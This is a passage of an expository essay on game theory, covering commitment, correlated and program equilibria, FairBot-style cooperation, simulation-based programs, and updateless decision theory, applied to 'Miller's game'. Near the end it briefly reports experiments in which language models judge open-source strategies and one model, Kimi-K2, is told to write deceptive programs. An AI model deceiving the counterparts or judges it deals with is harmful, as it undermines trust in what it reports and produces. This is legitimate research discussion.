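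The evidence on advance acceptance is much less favourable. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2020) used games like Moulin and Vial's, in which agreeing to the device is better for both players than the only equilibrium. Fewer than 10% of pairs accepted it. Among those who did not, 77% played the Nash equilibrium. Dislike of the gamble itself probably does not fully explain the refusals, because about 70% of participants accepted a lottery with the same payoffs when deciding alone. Forges and Ray suggest that the device may have put people off because it lets each player "win" in only one of its three outcomes. Player Two would win even less often under the device that is best for Player One in Miller's game, getting 2 with probability 3/13 and otherwise nothing.

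## Committing first to a mixed strategy

Signals fail in Miller's game because Player One will never follow an instruction to play B. Player One could fix this without a referee by committing to a mixed strategy before Player Two moves.

In the leader-follower version of a game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and then the other (the follower) picks a best response to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. Their standard example is a firm that sets its output before its competitor does. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the leader must be unable to back out and that the follower must see the commitment before moving.

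Here the leader commits to probabilities instead of a single move. Player One might let Player Two inspect a machine that picks B or C with set odds. Player Two then knows the odds but not the move. Conitzer points out that this differs from drawing lots over which move to commit to, because the follower would see the result of the draw before responding. If Player One tossed a fair coin in full view, committing to B on heads and C on tails, Player Two would answer B with Y and C with X, and Player One would average 1. If Player Two knew only that the coin was fair, Player One would average 4.

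### Solving Miller's game with each player in the lead

For each of the follower's moves, Conitzer finds the mixed strategy that gives the leader the highest expected payoff while keeping that move a best response. The best of these strategies is the leader's best commitment. Each one can be found quickly by solving a linear program, whereas nobody knows an efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game.

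Suppose Player One leads, picking A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*.

- X is a best response if C is at least twice as likely as B. Player One then gets 3*a* + 2*b*, which is at most 3.
- Y is a best response if C is at most twice as likely as B. Player One then gets 3*a* + 2*b* + 6*c*, and so wants as much C as this limit allows. One part B to two parts C averages 14/3, which is more than A pays, so Player One leaves A out.

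Player One therefore commits to playing B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. Player Two responds with Y, giving payoffs of (14/3, 2/3), which lies on the frontier.

At exactly these odds, however, X and Y both give Player Two 2/3, so Player Two could choose X, which would give Player One only 2/3. Player One can prevent this by raising the probability of B slightly, to 1/3 + *e*, and lowering that of C to 2/3 − *e*. Y then gives Player Two 2/3 + 2*e* and X gives 2/3 − *e*, so Player Two strictly prefers Y. This change lowers Player One's payoff by 4*e*, or 0.04 if *e* is 0.01.

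Because *e* can be as small as Player One likes, theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower chooses the reply that is best for the leader. Otherwise the leader would have no best commitment, since halving the concession would always be a little better. The assumption is unsafe when no concession can make the leader's preferred reply strictly best, either because the follower gets the same payoff whatever happens or because that reply is only ever tied for best. In Miller's game, X and Y are each strictly best against some mixtures, so Player One can secure either.

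Now suppose Player Two leads by committing to Y with probability *y*. If *y* is below 1/2, Player One picks A and Player Two gets nothing. If *y* is above 1/2, Player One picks C and Player Two gets 1 − *y*. Player Two therefore chooses *y* = 1/2, or slightly more to break the tie.

| Leader | Commitment | Reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | 3, 0 |
| Player One | B with probability 1/3, C with probability 2/3 | Y | 14/3, 2/3 |
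| Player Two | X and Y with probability 1/2 each | C | 3, 1/2 |

When Player Two leads, the payoffs fall well inside the frontier, which includes a point where Player One gets 3 and Player Two gets 3/2. Reaching that point requires Player One to play B, but B is not a best response to any mixture of X and Y that Player Two could commit to. Player Two gains from leading but gains more from following, and both players would prefer Player One to lead.

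Commitment also avoids Miller's objection to the standard solution. When Player One commits first, Player Two always gets to move and knows the odds of B and C, so Player Two doesn't have to interpret an event that the theory rules out.

Neither player would gain from committing to a single move. Player One would get at most 3, by committing to A. Player Two would get 0 from committing to either move, because Player One would respond to X with A and to Y with C.

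Player One's gain from leading depends entirely on B, the move that no rational player makes in the original game. Without B, Player Two would play X if Player One gave C any positive probability, and Player One could get no more than 3. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, note that an extra move can never hurt a leader, even if it is strictly dominated. In Nash equilibrium, however, an extra move can leave a player worse off.

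### How leading compares with equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gains nothing by committing first to a mixed strategy. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed such games by imagining two versions, one for each order of play, in which the second player knows the first player's mixed strategy. In both versions, the leader gets the same payoff as in equilibrium.

In other two-player games, the leader does at least as well as in their favourite Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is because the leader can commit to their own part of that equilibrium, and the follower's part is a best response to it. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) notes that this guarantee does not hold when the leader can commit only to a single move. In Matching Pennies, such a leader would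 lose every time.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that leading is also at least as good as any correlated equilibrium. When ties leave a range of possible payoffs for the leader, the result compares ranges.

*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives a simple proof that a leader who commits to a joint randomisation can do at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. The leader draws a pair of moves, makes one and recommends the other to the follower. The follower must still be willing to obey, but the leader is bound by the commitment, so the leader's own obedience inequalities no longer matter. Every correlated equilibrium satisfies the remaining conditions, so the leader can commit to the one with the highest payoff for the leader.

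The leader also doesn't need to vary the recommendation. Suppose Player One sometimes recommends X and sometimes Y, and does better on average when recommending Y. Player One could then recommend Y every time, and choose between A, B and C with the same odds as when it recommended Y before. Player Two would still follow the recommendation, because Y is a best response to those odds. A recommendation that never changes carries no information, so committing to a mixed strategy is just as good for the leader as committing to a joint randomisation.

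This is no longer true with three players. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge goes to one of two open places. A lion goes to either place or hides, and a photographer goes to either place or stays at home.

- The manager gets 2 for being in the same place as the lion, 1 if the lion is in the other open place, and 0 if it hides.
- The lion gets 1 if it avoids both people and 0 otherwise.
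- The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for a wasted trip.

The manager's best plan is to toss a coin to choose a place, privately send the lion to the other one, and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion is safe, and the manager gets 1. The photographer has no reason to go out, because an even chance of finding the lion is worth no more than staying at home.

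Without private messages, the manager can get at most 1/2. The lion comes out only if it knows which place the manager will avoid, but then the photographer knows too, and goes to that place if the lion is more likely than not to be there. Messages without commitment achieve nothing, because whenever the manager thought the lion might be in the other open place, going there would offer a chance of 2 instead of 1. The lion therefore hides.

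### When leading is strictly better

In a completely mixed equilibrium, both players use all their moves. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that, in games without ties, a leader can do strictly better than in such an equilibrium whenever the leader's equilibrium mixture is not also a maximin strategy.

Suppose the leader commits to the equilibrium mixture. The follower is indifferent between all replies, but the leader's payoff depends on the reply, because otherwise the mixture would be maximin. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over these replies, so at least one of them gives the leader more. The leader can secure that reply by changing the mixture slightly so that the follower strictly prefers it. In the limit, as this change shrinks to zero, the follower gets the equilibrium payoff and the leader gets more, which is a Pareto improvement.

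In Battle of the Sexes, the first player's equilibrium mixture gives the first player an expected payoff of 4/3 if the second picks ballet and 1/3 if the second picks boxing. If the first player commits to ballet with probability slightly above 2/3, the second player's best reply is ballet. Committing to ballet every time is even better in this game, giving payoffs of (2, 1).

Inspectors can benefit in the same way. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector who announces the probability of an inspection and is bound by it. Without commitment, the other party must sometimes break the rules, since otherwise the inspector would have no reason to inspect. With commitment, the inspector can inspect with the same probability as in equilibrium and is strictly better off, because the other party always complies.

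Commitment can also help where correlation can't. In the version of Matching Pennies that pays the second player a bonus of 1 whenever the first shows heads, no signal improves on the equilibrium payoffs of (0, 1/2). But if the second player commits to showing heads slightly more than half the time, the first player will always show heads to match, and the payoffs approach (0, 1). The first player gains nothing by committing first, because their equilibrium mixture is already maximin.

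Committing first does not always beat a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players agree to follow a device's instructions before hearing them. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so both name 2 in the only Nash equilibrium.

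Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that a leader should name 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability. The follower answers 99, and both average 98⅓. This is much closer to how people play in experiments than the equilibrium is. A device that tells both players to name 100 half the time and 98 otherwise gives each of them slightly more, an average of 99. In Miller's game, Player One instead does better by leading, getting 14/3 compared with at most 54/13 from a device that both players would accept in advance.

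### When the follower loses

A leader's gain can come at the follower's expense. Conitzer uses a common example of the advantage of commitment, with the leader choosing the row:

| | Follower picks left | Follower picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader picks down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up strictly dominates down for the leader, so in equilibrium the players choose up and left and get 1 each. If the leader commits to down, the follower answers right and the payoffs are (2, 1), which helps the leader without hurting the follower. But the leader does even better by committing to down only slightly more than half the time. Right is still the best response, and the payoffs approach (2.5, 0.5), so the follower gets about half as much as in equilibrium.

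Leonardos and Melolidakis study games with two moves each and no ties. They show that the follower can do worse than in every Nash equilibrium only if the leader has a strictly dominated move and can use it to make the follower indifferent without getting less than the leader's equilibrium payoff. When the leader can do this, the follower does worse than in equilibrium if their equilibrium payoff is above their security level. In Conitzer's game, the follower's security level is 1/2 and their equilibrium payoff is 1.

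The follower's loss can be larger when the leader has more moves. In another of Leonardos and Melolidakis's examples, the leader has three moves and the follower two. Committing first raises the leader's payoff from 3/7 to 2 and cuts the follower's from 7/5 to 0.

In any game, a follower can respond with a maximin strategy, so they never get less than their security level. The equilibrium payoffs of Miller's two players, 3 and 0, are also their security levels, so neither can do worse than in equilibrium by letting the other lead.

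### Carrying out an unwelcome draw

Player One's machine picks B one time in three, and when it does, Player One would still rather play C. Similarly, when Player Two commits first and the draw is Y, Player Two would rather play X, because X gives a higher payoff against C.

Any commitment that gives the leader a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium also gives the leader a reason to break it. The follower is already making a best response, so if the leader's strategy were also a best response, the two strategies would form a Nash equilibrium. The leader must therefore have another strategy that would give a higher payoff against the follower's.

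Some useful commitments do not need to bind the leader in this way. In Chicken, a driver who commits to daring will not want to swerve once the other driver has decided to swerve. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that in games without ties, whenever a single move is the leader's best commitment, that move and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. So in these games, a leader who wants to do better than in every equilibrium must commit to a mixture and be bound by it.

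### Checking the odds

The follower also has to know the leader's odds, but a single move reveals little about them. Suppose Player One claims to have committed to C with probability 2/3 but in fact always plays C. After moving, Player Two sees that Player One played C, but this is only one and a half times as likely if Player One is cheating as it is if the claim is true.

Mixed commitments are easier to believe when the leader acts repeatedly. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, explains that theorists assume such commitments in security games because an attacker can watch the defender many times and learn the probabilities before attacking. Conitzer and Korzhyk mention two systems built on this approach, one for placing checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and another for assigning air marshals to flights.

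Miller's players meet once, so Player Two would have to inspect the machine itself. If there were a record of past draws, it would need to be long, because after 100 draws an estimate of a probability near 2/3 is typically off by about five percentage points. If Player Two estimates the chance of C at 70%, X looks better than Y. A leader who expects such errors should therefore make more than a tiny concession. For example, committing to C with probability 0.6 would still give Player One 4.4 and raise Player Two's payoff to 0.8.

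### What if the follower might misread the commitment?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the advantage of moving first. In Conitzer's game, suppose the leader commits to a single move and the follower misreads it 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will choose down will treat seeing "up" as a misreading and pick right anyway. But a leader who expects right whatever the follower sees would rather choose up and get 3. So choosing down for certain cannot be part of an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium without mixing is again up and left.

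The same reasoning applies to a mixture. If Player Two were certain that Player One had set the machine to pick B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3, Player Two would dismiss any other reading as an error and pick Y. Player One could then set the machine to always pick C.

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria. The game he analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader-follower result when the noise is small.

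Conitzer's game has one too. The leader chooses down 99% of the time and up 1%. A follower who sees "up" thinks it equally likely that the leader chose up or that the follower misread "down". The follower is then indifferent between left and right, and can pick left about 51% of the time. A follower who sees "down" picks right. These odds make the leader indifferent between up and down, so neither player has a reason to deviate. The leader gets about 1.99, compared with 2 if the follower sees the move perfectly and 1 without commitment.

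The mixed equilibrium works because the follower has a reason to take surprising observations seriously. But the equilibrium in which commitment is worthless also exists, so the players' expectations still matter. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) tested Bagwell's prediction in four versions of a similar game, with signals of different quality, and found no support for the prediction among experienced players.

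A small cost of observing the leader can cause the same problem as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to see the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were hidden. If the follower is already sure what the leader has done, it has no reason to pay to check, and the leader then has no reason to stick to that action.

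Mixing can again preserve the value of commitment in some cases. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests in which the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves this value in full.

### When both players want to lead

Both players in Miller's game prefer Player One to lead, so they have no reason to fight over who does. But Player One could still do badly if both committed at the same time. If Player One committed to playing B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3, while Player Two committed to an even mixture of X and Y, Player One would get only 8/3, which is less than A guarantees. Player Two would get 2/3, the same as from following Player One.

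In the version of Chicken where each driver gets 3 if both swerve, both want to commit first, because a driver who commits to daring gets 4 and leaves the follower with 1. If both commit to daring before seeing the other's choice, they crash.

The option to commit can therefore leave both drivers worse off. Suppose each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to wait or commit to daring. If only one commits, the other sees this and swerves. If both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium and average 2.

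| | Second driver commits | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| First driver commits | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First driver waits | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

This is another game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver commits with probability 2/3 and expects 4/3, less than the 2 each would average if neither could commit. The chance of a crash rises from 25% to about 47%. The game also has equilibria in which one driver commits and the other waits, but each driver prefers to be the one who commits.

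The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called such contests commitment races in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*. He worried that agents who expect others to yield to commitments will want to commit as soon as possible, before they have thought carefully about the consequences.

Game theorists have tried to explain who would lead. Leonardos and Melolidakis describe a model by Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky in which another game decides the order of moves. They doubt that adding a game with its own rules settles the question, and think nobody has yet answered it conclusively. They also discuss Robert Rosenthal's proposal to distrust any Nash equilibrium that would not survive if either player could lead. None of the equilibria in Miller's game passes this test, since whoever leads can do better.

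Racing to commit first is worthwhile only if the other player will give way. A driver could try to remove the incentive to race by swerving only 70% of the time against someone who has committed to daring. Daring first would then yield 2.8 on average, less than the 3 that each driver gets if both swerve. If the other driver dares anyway, the driver with this policy gets 0.7 on average instead of the 1 from always swerving.

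But the driver must commit to this policy, because a driver facing a committed opponent would rather swerve for certain. The driver must also be willing to swerve against someone who swerves, even though daring would then give a payoff of 4. The policy deters only opponents who learn of it before they commit, and a race to commit first rewards drivers who commit without checking what their opponent has done.

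## Commitments that depend on the other player's commitment

Racing to commit is dangerous because a player who commits to a fixed strategy can't respond to the other's commitment. A conditional commitment can, because it specifies a response to each commitment the other player might make. To make this precise, suppose each player submits a computer program that plays the game for them and can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit a 1988 paper by Howard with the idea and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, with developing it formally.

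A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which each player submits a program, so neither player can gain by changing only their own program. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz uses a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1.

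### Programs for Miller's game

The same trick works for the coin toss between B and C. Player One's program tosses the coin if Player Two's program has the expected text, and picks A otherwise. Player Two's program picks Y if Player One's has the expected text, and X otherwise. If each program had to quote the other in full, neither player could finish writing. Tennenholtz avoids this by having both players submit a single text with instructions for each role:

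```
If the other program's text is the same as this one:
    as Player One, pick B or C with probability 1/2 each
    as Player Two, pick Y
Otherwise:
    as Player One, pick A
    as Player Two, pick X
```

If both submit this text, the payoffs are (4, 1), and neither player gains by submitting something else. If Player One does so, Player Two's program picks X, and Player One gets at most 3. If Player Two does so, Player One's program picks A, and Player Two gets 0.

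Like the leader's machine, the program has to bind Player One, who would still rather play C when the coin lands on B. But neither player has to go first, and Player Two's program can read the odds instead of estimating them from past draws.

The players are still classically rational. Each chooses a program while treating the other's program as fixed, and only the programs' moves depend on each other. If the programs couldn't read each other, Player One's program would be a mixture of A, B and C, and Player Two's a mixture of X and Y, so every equilibrium would again pay (3, 0).

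### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz proves that a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by mixing independently and it gives each of them at least their security level. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games.

The proof uses the program above, but replaces the coin toss and Y with whatever mixtures produce the desired payoffs, and replaces A and X with the strategies that hold the other player's payoff down as far as possible. In a two-player game, the lowest payoff that one player can force on the other is the other's security level, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so a player who changes programs can't get more than that. No equilibrium can give a player less, because a player can always submit a program that ignores the other's text and plays a maximin strategy.

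In Miller's game, the players can achieve every improvement on the equilibrium payoffs by mixing independently, so the theorem covers the whole triangle with corners (3, 0), (3, 3/2) and (6, 0), including its edges.

The theorem requires programs that finish running. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a language without loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) instead allows general programs and lowers a player's payoff the longer their program runs.

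### When the players need a shared draw

Independent mixing is not always enough. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) uses a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market.

| | Second firm enters | Second firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First firm enters | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| First firm stays out | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Entering strictly dominates staying out, so (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff, with or without a correlating signal. If each firm enters independently with probability *s*, each expects 10*s* − 9*s*². This peaks at 2 7/9 when *s* = 5/9, which is the highest equal payoff available under Tennenholtz's theorem. If a shared coin flip decided which firm enters, each would expect 5.

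Kalai and colleagues show how the players can create this coin themselves. Each submits a proposed joint randomisation, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the proposed randomisations match, a fixed rule adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the remainder to draw a pair of moves. If one player picks their number uniformly at random, the remainder is also uniform whatever number the other submits, so the other cannot rig the draw. If the proposed randomisations differ, both players make their fallback moves, each chosen to hold the other to their security level. A firm that proposes a different randomisation therefore gets at most 1.

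This lottery lets the players achieve any payoff pair that joint randomisation can produce, as long as it gives both at least their security levels. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, the couple can get 3/2 each without an outside coin. Miller's players don't need the lottery because they can reach the frontier by mixing separately.

The scheme also works without code. In another of the paper's examples, a divorcing couple play a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. Both spouses do best to hire flexible lawyers, so they cooperate.

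Conditional commitments can contradict each other if they depend on the other player's final move. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a commitment respond only to the other player's commitment, here the text of the other shop's advertisement. Each player may also decline to commit. The other's commitment can respond to the refusal, but not to the move the uncommitted player then picks. In Miller's game, Player Two could commit to playing X if Player One declines, which is enough to hold Player One to 3.

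### Replacing exact matches with proofs

Cooperation that depends on the programs having identical text is fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the programs will defect against each other. Miller's players can't communicate, so they would have to arrive at the same text by chance or by similar reasoning. If the texts differed, their programs would pick A and X, and the players would be back at (3, 0).

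*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. This looks circular when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then by the theorem the system can also prove the statement itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains how this applies to the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If a proof of the statement existed, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This implication follows from FairBot's code, so it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then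 provable too, so FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The argument carries over to Miller's game. Suppose Player One's program tosses the coin if it finds a proof that Player Two's program will pick Y, and otherwise picks A. Suppose Player Two's program picks Y if it finds a proof that Player One's program will toss the coin, and otherwise picks X. A proof that Player One's program tosses the coin and Player Two's picks Y would give each program the proof it is looking for, so both things would happen. By Löb's theorem, the statement that both happen is therefore provable, and the payoffs are (4, 1). If the formal system proves only true statements, neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Player Two's program picks Y only if Player One's program actually tosses the coin.

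The programs no longer need the same text, or even the same language. But a search through all possible proofs may never end. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for searches that limit the length of the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program of this kind called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each seems to need a proof about a proof about a proof, and so on forever. Duclaux and colleagues have checked their results about such programs with Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer.

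Proofs are much harder to find for programs that were not designed with proofs in mind. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

### Replacing proofs with simulation

A program could also predict another's move by simulating it, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches a run that cooperates outright, and every earlier run copies that. With *ε* at 5%, the chain is 20 runs long on average. Against this program, one that always defects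 gets 5 when the program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.2, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

One simulation is not enough to tell which mixed strategy a program plays. If Player Two's program simulates Player One's and gets C, Player One may have submitted a program that flips a fair coin or one that always picks C. Oesterheld's method also fails with three or more players, because each program would have to simulate several others and the simulations could multiply without end.

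*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves both problems by having the programs simulate a repeated game. Each program draws a random number of earlier rounds. If the number is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise it simulates every program in each of those rounds and responds to the whole history. It gives the simulated programs a shortened list of random numbers, so they have fewer earlier rounds to simulate and the process must end.

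A mixture can now be a fixed pattern, such as B in odd rounds and C in even ones. The real move falls in a random round, so it is B about half the time. But another program can compute which move to expect in each simulated round, so it can detect a departure from the pattern.

If the programs all read the same random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that joint randomisation can produce, provided every player gets strictly more than the others could hold them to. Without shared numbers, they can't always detect cheating in the real run. Suppose Player One submits a program that follows the pattern on most runs but plays C in every round on a small fraction *d* of them. Player Two's program simulates it with different random numbers, so the simulation shows cheating with probability *d* whether or not the real run cheats.

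Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on *q*, the probability with which Player One is supposed to pick C. Player One gains 4 whenever C replaces B, for an expected gain of about 4*d*(1 − *q*). Player Two's program picks X when it detects the cheating, so Player One loses 6 whenever C comes up, for an expected loss of about 6*dq*. Player One therefore gains by cheating a little if *q* is below 2/5. By a similar calculation, if *q* is above 4/5, Player Two gains by sometimes playing X, even when Player One's program responds with A.

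Under Cooper and colleagues' conditions, these programs can therefore sustain the frontier between (3.6, 1.2) and (5.2, 0.4), but not the parts beyond either end. The coin toss is inside this range. If Player One cheats on a fraction *d* of runs, their payoff falls from 4 to 4 − *d* − 3*d*². Other simulation-based programs can sustain some equilibria that these can't, but Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can match Tennenholtz's theorem in every game.

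### Paying to learn the other player's odds

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a more limited kind of transparency, in which only one player can simulate the other, and only for a fee. In its main example, Alice can walk out, which gives both players 0, or trust Bob's robot with her money. If the robot cooperates, both get 20. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100, so without simulation Alice walks out.

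Earlier work showed that both players can do better if Alice can pay a small fee to simulate the robot and learn its actual move. The same held in every generalised trust game, meaning a game where both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if Bob could commit to a single move. Kovařík and colleagues ask what happens if the simulation reveals only the probabilities of the robot's moves.

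In the example, simulation no longer helps. Bob can lower the robot's chance of cooperating from 100% to 99% and Alice will still trust it, so he can keep lowering it until it reaches 5/6. Trusting the robot is then worth exactly 0 to Alice, so she can't recover the fee. She stops simulating, and the outcome is the same as in the game without simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own, simulating probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than all the equilibria of the original game. The proof assumes that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both players.

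The result changes if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust pays both players 10 if the robot cooperates, but costs Alice only 25 and gains Bob 25 if it defects. If the chance of cooperation falls below about 88%, Alice switches from full to partial trust, which is worse for Bob. Bob therefore has a reason to stop at 88%, where trusting him is worth about 5.9 to Alice, enough to cover a fee of 2. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob occasionally submits a robot that always defects and Alice sometimes trusts partially without checking, but both are still better off. The paper also finds that simulation can help when players need to coordinate as well as trust each other, or when the simulated player needs some privacy.

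Miller's game turns out like the first example. Suppose Player Two can pay to learn the odds in Player One's program. Player One has no reason to make B likelier than in the leader's best mixture. Player Two is indifferent between X and Y against that mixture, so they can pick X without paying. X is also the best reply to a program that always picks C. If Player One can pay instead, Player Two has no reason to make Y likelier than 1/2, and at 1/2 Player One gets no more from C than from A. In either case, nobody pays for a simulation, and the payoffs remain (3, 0).

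### Mediators who play for those who delegate

A trusted person could do the same job as a pair of programs. In *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz consider a mediator who offers to play for the players. Each player can decline, but the mediator's moves can depend on who accepts.

In Miller's game, the mediator could announce the following rules:

- If both players delegate, the mediator tosses a coin between B and C for Player One and picks Y for Player Two.
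- If only Player One delegates, the mediator picks A.
- If only Player Two delegates, the mediator picks X.

Both players delegate, because Player One gets 4 by delegating and at most 3 by refusing, while Player Two gets 1 by delegating and 0 by refusing.

This mediator is more powerful than the referee in a coarse correlated equilibrium because it can answer a refusal with X. The referee has to waste some of the draws on A to deter Player One from refusing.

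Monderer and Tennenholtz want arrangements that also survive when several players refuse together. The blog post *Freaky unfairness* gives a three-player example in which programs that check whether their texts match do not achieve this. Each player nominates someone, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300, which they may share. Three matching programs can split the money equally and shut out any one player who submits something else. But two players who switch together can take $150 each. Any other division is also vulnerable, because any two players can always take the full $300.

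### Language models as readers

A language model might be able to judge programs that are too messy for proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with every name replaced by a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on strategies that randomise, which is a drawback for Miller's game.

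An error rate of this size need not ruin the coin toss. Suppose each player's program uses a model that wrongly rejects an honest program 12% of the time. The payoffs fall from (4, 1) to about (3.56, 0.83), which is still better for both players than (3, 0). To gain by submitting a program that always picks C, Player One would have to fool Player Two's model about 60% of the time. A player who wrote deliberately misleading code might achieve that, and the test used only ordinary strategies, not ones designed to deceive. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had a model, Kimi-K2, write and revise programs for repeated games. When they told it to use deception, it did not substantially outperform its opponents, though they ran only ten trials of each pairing.

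Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code, for a game in which one player either shares a sum with another or keeps it all. He had Claude Opus 4.6 apply each strategy to every other. A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, earned the highest total, and one that never shares earned the lowest. The ranking depends on which nine strategies he included. When Mirror meets itself, its text doesn't determine whether both players share or neither does, and the model had both share.

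### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem has the same gap on a larger scale. It shows that Miller's players can sustain (4, 1), but also that they can sustain every other point in the triangle, including wasteful ones such as (4, 1/3). Even (3, 0) remains possible because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, any equilibrium in pure strategies survives when the players submit programs that ignore each other. If Player One's program always picks A and Player Two's always picks X, neither player can gain by changing programs.

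Requiring that the players could not both gain by changing programs together would rule out the wasteful equilibria. It would still leave every point on the frontier from (3, 3/2) to (6, 0), and the players rank those points in opposite orders.

This matters because the players choose their programs separately. Suppose Player One submits the matching text for a two-thirds chance of C, and Player Two submits the text for a fair coin. Neither program finds a match, so they pick A and X. Player Two could avoid this with a more flexible program that picks Y whenever B is at least half as likely as C. But if Player One expects this, it will leave Player Two with barely more than it would get from X, so each player wants the other to be the flexible one.

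## Whether updateless agents would reach the frontier

Programs can sustain the coin toss between B and C by reading each other's code. Miller's players have no code to read, but they may know a lot about each other's reasoning, and some decision theorists think this could be enough to sustain the coin toss. They hold that a rational player chooses a policy instead of a single move, and takes into account that the other player may be solving the same problem in the same way.

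### Two claims in one theory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. In standard decision theory, an agent that learns something revises its probabilities and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. An updateless agent instead picks the response that would have looked best before it learned the new information.

A thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov published the same year shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Once the coin lands tails, paying gains you nothing, so an agent that updates refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

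Dai's agent is a program that works out what would follow if its own code produced a given output. Any copy of the program produces the same output, and any accurate prediction matches it, so the agent counts the behaviour of copies and predictors among the results of its choice. In 2010, Dai revised the theory to deal with copies in different positions. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, must each pick one of two options, and each gets $10 if they pick different ones. An agent that considers only what number 1 should do can't tell what number 2 will pick. The revised agent chooses a plan for both copies, such as the first option for number 1 and the second for number 2, and each copy carries out its part.

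The theory combines two claims:

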